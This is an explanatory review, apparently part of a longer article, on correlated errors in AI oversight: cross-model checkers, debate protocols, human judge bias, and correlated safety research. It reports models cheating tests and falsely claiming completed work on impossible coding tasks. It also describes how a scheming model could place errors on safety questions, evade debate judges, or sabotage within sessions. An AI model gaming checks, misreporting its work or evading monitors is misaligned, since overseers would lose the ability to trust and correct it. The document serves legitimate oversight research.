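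On MMLU, the checker's advantage wasn't clearly related to how much more accurate it was than the first model, so a different model of similar strength could be useful. But the benefit depended on the task. For Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions, the model's own uncertainty scored 0.89, while the improbability of those answers under Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.77. All the models had 8 billion weights or fewer.

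Tan and colleagues compared several checkers for self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions. A classifier that used Qwen's internal activations scored 0.825. Adding activations from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B raised the score to 0.845, and using Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. These classifiers need training examples labeled right or wrong.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) also finds that comparing one model's samples soon reaches a limit, and that a second model can improve error detection beyond it. Consulting the second model only when the first one's samples disagree would save money but miss every self-consistent error. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper listed at the ICML 2026 conference, suggests instead that agreement itself may be a warning sign. However, the nine judges were right far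 more often when they agreed than when they didn't, so treating agreement as a warning sign in general would also misdirect effort.

A checker's judgment has to be independent enough of the model it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking usually works better when the two models come from different families. As models became stronger, they became less useful for checking their own work but more useful for checking the work of models from other families.

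A checker from a different model family can still be too similar to the model it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether the answers of 39 others were correct, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose answers were more similar to its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Someone choosing a checker can test for this problem by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often the checker accepts the other model's mistakes.

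## What persistent errors mean for overseeing AI systems

Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, could let people supervise work that is too complex to check in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes a step, and they continue until they disagree only about which version of a code library the program uses. The judge can check that fact without understanding the program. A false claim should have a flaw that the opponent can expose, so honest answers should win.

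A dishonest system can sometimes hide a flaw in its argument so well that neither side can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* for this problem. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator, a second system, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and gains only if it is right. The estimator can win without locating the flaw, as long as the prover can't tell where the probabilities are wrong.

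Under certain conditions, a prover that has reached equilibrium answers more than 1 − 5δ of randomly drawn questions correctly. The tolerance δ allows for questions on which the system has no reliable argument and for training that stops slightly short of the best strategy. With δ = 0.2%, almost 1% of the answers could be wrong. The theorem uses average rewards, so a system that falls slightly short of the maximum could be a little unreliable on every question or completely wrong on a few, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

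Training may not reach an equilibrium. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that agents trained on prover-estimator games settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

### Where the remaining failures fall

Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures, a share ε of the questions, as randomly placed. UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a model advanced enough to choose which questions it fails on. If a user's question is drawn at random, the chance of a failure is ε either way. The model's choice matters when a user has a particular question that the model has reason to answer falsely.

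Suppose a model answers a million questions and gives false answers to ten of them, all among the 200 that concern the safety of its own code. Its average error rate ε is 0.001%, but its error rate on the safety questions is 5%. If it recognises the ten questions in any wording, p(x) is 1 for each of them, and a user who asks one of them in eleven different wordings will get the same false answer eleven times. A user who assumed that each query had an independent 0.001% chance of error would calculate that the chance of a wrong majority was practically zero, and would take the vote as confirmation of the false answer.

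Even if the model recognises only nine in ten wordings and answers the rest truthfully, a majority vote over eleven wordings will still be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. But there is a 69% chance that at least one of the eleven answers will be true, so a user who investigates every disagreement is much more likely to notice the problem than one who looks only at the majority answer.

Random testing finds persistent errors slowly. If one question in 100,000 triggers such an error, a tester would need about 300,000 random questions for a 95% chance of finding one, and would need to know the right answers. A random self-reduction would avoid this problem by hiding from the model which question the user cares about, but a rewording necessarily reveals the question.

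### Errors with and without intent

The arithmetic is the same for an honest mistake that a model repeats in every wording. There is direct evidence of such mistakes. For example, about a third of the errors in the study by Kim, Gal and colleagues were not corrected by any rewording.

The concern that a model might deliberately place its errors is so far based mostly on what a capable model could do. UK AISI presents strategic placement as a worst case to plan for, not as something observed in a deployed model. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes a related danger called a backdoor, where someone modifies a system to behave differently on a particular trigger input. It may be impossible to detect the backdoor before the system receives the trigger. But because a person puts the backdoor there, it doesn't show that a model would adopt such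 a pattern by itself.

Whether a model intends to deceive affects which remedies work. In Kim and colleagues' study, the option to answer "I don't know" exposed most of the persistent errors, but a model trying to deceive would have no reason to use it.

Training can also concentrate a model's errors where people miss them, even if the model doesn't intend to hide them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI agents that do safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers don't catch. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10% of its answers and reviewers can spot four fifths of them. If training removes every mistake the reviewers can spot, the error rate falls to 2%, but the same reviewers can't catch any of the remaining errors,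 even if they look again.

Some current failures cluster on particular kinds of task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures are weak evidence of how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, but they show that an average over all tasks can hide a very high failure rate on some of them.

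### Asking the judge again

The human judge in a debate can make persistent errors too. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written for UK AISI, Irving models each answer the judge gives to a question x as a random draw from a probability distribution H(x). Consulting the judge repeatedly is then like sampling repeatedly from a language model, so a vote over many answers would remove noise but not systematic errors.

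Repeated consultations with a real person wouldn't even be independent, because people remember what they said. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people to estimate facts such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, then asked them to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error. An immediate second guess gave roughly a tenth of the gain that another person's guess would have given, and a delayed one gave roughly a third.

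In *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments*, Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) studied the same effect in 1.2 million guesses from three prize competitions. The average of many guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people. Both studies concern numerical estimates, where averaging takes the place of voting, so their figures don't apply directly to yes-or-no judgments.

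Asking several people helps more than asking one person again, but only to the extent that they make different errors. UK AISI warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

### Judges who have seen the AI's answer

Judges may also err together because they have all seen the same AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can oversee a model they know is usually right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They answered alone, then again after a conversation with a language model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four.

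Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. When that answer was wrong, participants still reached the right one in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so its original error was not persistent. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined what they learned from different questions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues note that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose false beliefs are consistent with one another. A majority vote across rewordings also leaves those errors in place.

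Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it made them more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong, although that comparison was exploratory.

The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer.

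Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The online sources may also explain part of the effect. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time, so the sources must have been hard to interpret or misleading. The research still had some value, since confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

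When judges on a panel defer to an AI, the AI acts like the opinion leader in the jury model of Boland, Proschan and Tong. If each judge errs 27% of the time alone but adopts the AI's answer a third of the time, each is wrong about 51% of the time when the AI is wrong. That is just enough for the majority of a very large panel to repeat every error the AI makes. Hiding the AI's answer from the judges would help, though Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may guess it. For example, a judge deciding whether a generally excellent model is telling the truth about its own goals may already lean towards believing it.

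Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. They suggest that participants often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, and its benefit shrinks as models improve. In the version published in 2026, they stress that their negative results apply to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about the prospects of AI oversight in general.

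### A protocol that allows for errors in unknown places

Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on some questions, making up at most a share ε of some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which. In his debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may declare a set of questions unreliable, as long as it makes up no more than ε of μ. When the judge answers one of those questions during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with whatever he likes.

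If Alice wins anyway, she would also win with errors on any set of questions of that size, including the set on which the judge is actually wrong. Suppose she supports a claim with 30 separate judgments, 20 of them in her favour, and a simple majority decides. If Bob can overwrite any four, she keeps at least 16 and wins. She would lose if the claim depended on a single judgment, because Bob could overwrite it. The aim is a protocol that reports uncertainty instead of an answer whenever a share ε of wrong answers could flip the result. Majority voting instead returns its most confident answers on questions where the judge is consistently wrong.

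Bob's set may be far too large to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, nicknamed Cliff, at the start of the debate. The protocol puts each question to Cliff separately and resets him every time, so he can't adapt his choices to earlier ones. It also tests him on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. The drawback is that Cliff has to work out in advance which questions will matter.

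Choosing μ is also difficult. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally answer, for which there may be some evidence of how often they are wrong. But skilled debaters might steer the argument towards strange questions that people very rarely face, and the judge could be wrong on most of those while being wrong on less than ε of the normal ones. The alternative is the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can observe this distribution, but they still have to assume that the judge is reliable on it.

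A comment on the proposal raised the opposite worry, that Bob might be too strong. It compared the judge to an oracle that can determine whether any program will eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to any one program, so Bob could overwrite them all. Similarly, if μ covers a million questions and ε is 0.1%, Bob can overwrite 1,000 answers, more than enough to cancel all 30 of Alice's judgments. The protocol would then be safe but would report uncertainty almost everywhere. This depends on Bob choosing his set after seeing the question under debate, as he does in the version with Cliff.

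Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could choose a value for ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known answers to compare the judges' answers with. The reply suggested two ways to choose ε. In some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers, which can be used to measure how often ordinary judges are wrong. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little.

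Neither method is fully satisfying. If the expert teams have the same biases as the ordinary judges, comparing the two will underestimate ε. The other method finds the largest ε that the system can tolerate, which may be smaller than the judges' true error rate. Even the reply describes this option as one that "isn't amazing".

### Independent evidence in debate

Correlated errors affect the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate in a different way. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, that can remain the majority finding even if several of those studies are discounted. A long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is much less stable.

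Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an unstable argument stable. The prover supplies several independent pieces of evidence for each judgment the argument needs, and a majority vote over them replaces the single judgment. If each piece is reliable given the outcomes of the others, adding more pieces makes a wrong majority rarer. But if there is a 10% chance that all the pieces rest on the same false premise and therefore support the wrong judgment, the majority will be wrong at least 10% of the time, however many pieces the prover supplies.

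The protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. The judge's answers about each piece would be expected to agree whether the pieces are independent evidence for a true claim or share a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that independence has to be established from other knowledge, such as an understanding of what caused each piece of evidence.

Without stability, the original protocol is less useful but still safe, because an honest estimator can defeat a false claim whether or not the argument is stable. But with the voting step, the debate establishes what the majority of the evidence supports, which may differ from the truth if the evidence is correlated. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, aims to formalise the problem, though according to the post, nobody who works on debate had checked it.

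UK AISI lists the independence of evidence as an open research problem. An AI could make people overconfident by presenting many arguments that look separate but have one source. The Institute asks how to recognise independence in practice, and the answer may differ between experimental data and abstract argument. It also asks whether weaker forms of independence would be enough for the proofs, and whether debate could settle questions about independence itself. The same judges would decide those debates, so a bias they share about what counts as separate evidence could affect the result.

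### Combining research by related models

Bowkis and colleagues describe how the same problem could arise if AI agents do most of the research on whether their successors are safe. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming (here, covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rely on one theory of how models behave and the theory is wrong, the true risk could be much higher than it appears from the papers.

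Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of scheming start at even and each paper halves them. Ten independent papers bring the odds down to 1 to 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all the papers is false, in which case they provide no evidence and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. This is about fifty times the original estimate of 0.1%, even though every paper may be correct given its assumptions.

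Human scientists also share assumptions and methods, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated because the agents have the same weights, training data and training process. Agents trained against the same reward model (a model that scores their work during training) inherit its biases. Using agents from different developers would probably reduce the correlation, but separately built models also share many errors.

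Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal that their errors are connected. Suppose the first two papers are each wrong half the time, independently, and a third is wrong if exactly one of them is wrong and right otherwise. Any two of the three papers then look independent, with an error correlation ρ of 0, but whether two of them are wrong determines whether the third is. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on one another like this. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out may fail at the same time.

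They also doubt that current oversight methods can handle the problem. Debate usually breaks a claim into steps that together imply it, but a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain findings, which requires knowing how they are related. Relying on only a few key papers makes that easier, but then people have to trust the agent that picks them. An existing technique, the Bayesian belief network, might help by mapping which findings depend on which assumptions, though it can include only the dependencies somebody has thought of.

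### When a small share of errors is acceptable

Many uses of AI can tolerate a small share of errors, even if those errors occur in the worst cases. Suppose a company uses a model to process 10,000 invoices, at most 1% of the results are wrong, and no mistake can cost more than $50. The total loss can't exceed $5,000, whether the mistakes are random, systematic or deliberate. The average error rate is enough to bound the loss because the harm from each error is limited and the harms add up.

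Buhl and colleagues use this idea in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They would have to show that training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game and that the system rarely errs at such an equilibrium. They would also have to show that continued training keeps the error rate below ε during use, and that errors at this rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. For this last step, they assume the worst about every remaining error because they can't reliably tell where the judges fail.

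Buhl and colleagues give the example of an AI system working as a researcher inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. They argue that serious sabotage would take many bad actions, more than the system could manage in one session at its permitted error rate.

That argument works only if the error rate holds within each session, not just on average across sessions. Suppose a session has 2,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, a session has two bad actions on average, and ten or more occur in about one session in 20,000. But the average would be the same if one session in every thousand consisted entirely of bad actions and the rest had none. Resetting the data centre stops one session from passing messages to the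 next, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate even without communicating.

The plan also includes a check that works like a vote. A version of the model debates the quality of the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a flawed paper had a 30% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass ten in a row about six times in a million. But a paper with a flaw that exploits a bias in the judges could pass all ten. Buhl and colleagues recognise this, and base their case on the claim that a flaw that escapes detection so reliably would be too hard to produce.

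The argument doesn't extend to uses where a single error could be disastrous. For those, Buhl and colleagues suggest having the system generate many candidate actions and applying the training process to them before it acts. This would reduce the risk further if bad candidates were scattered at random, but not if the system's errors on a critical decision affected all the candidates. They also think it plausible that people make fewer errors about severe matters than about trivial ones, which would leave mostly harmless mistakes, but they present this as a hope that still needs evidence.
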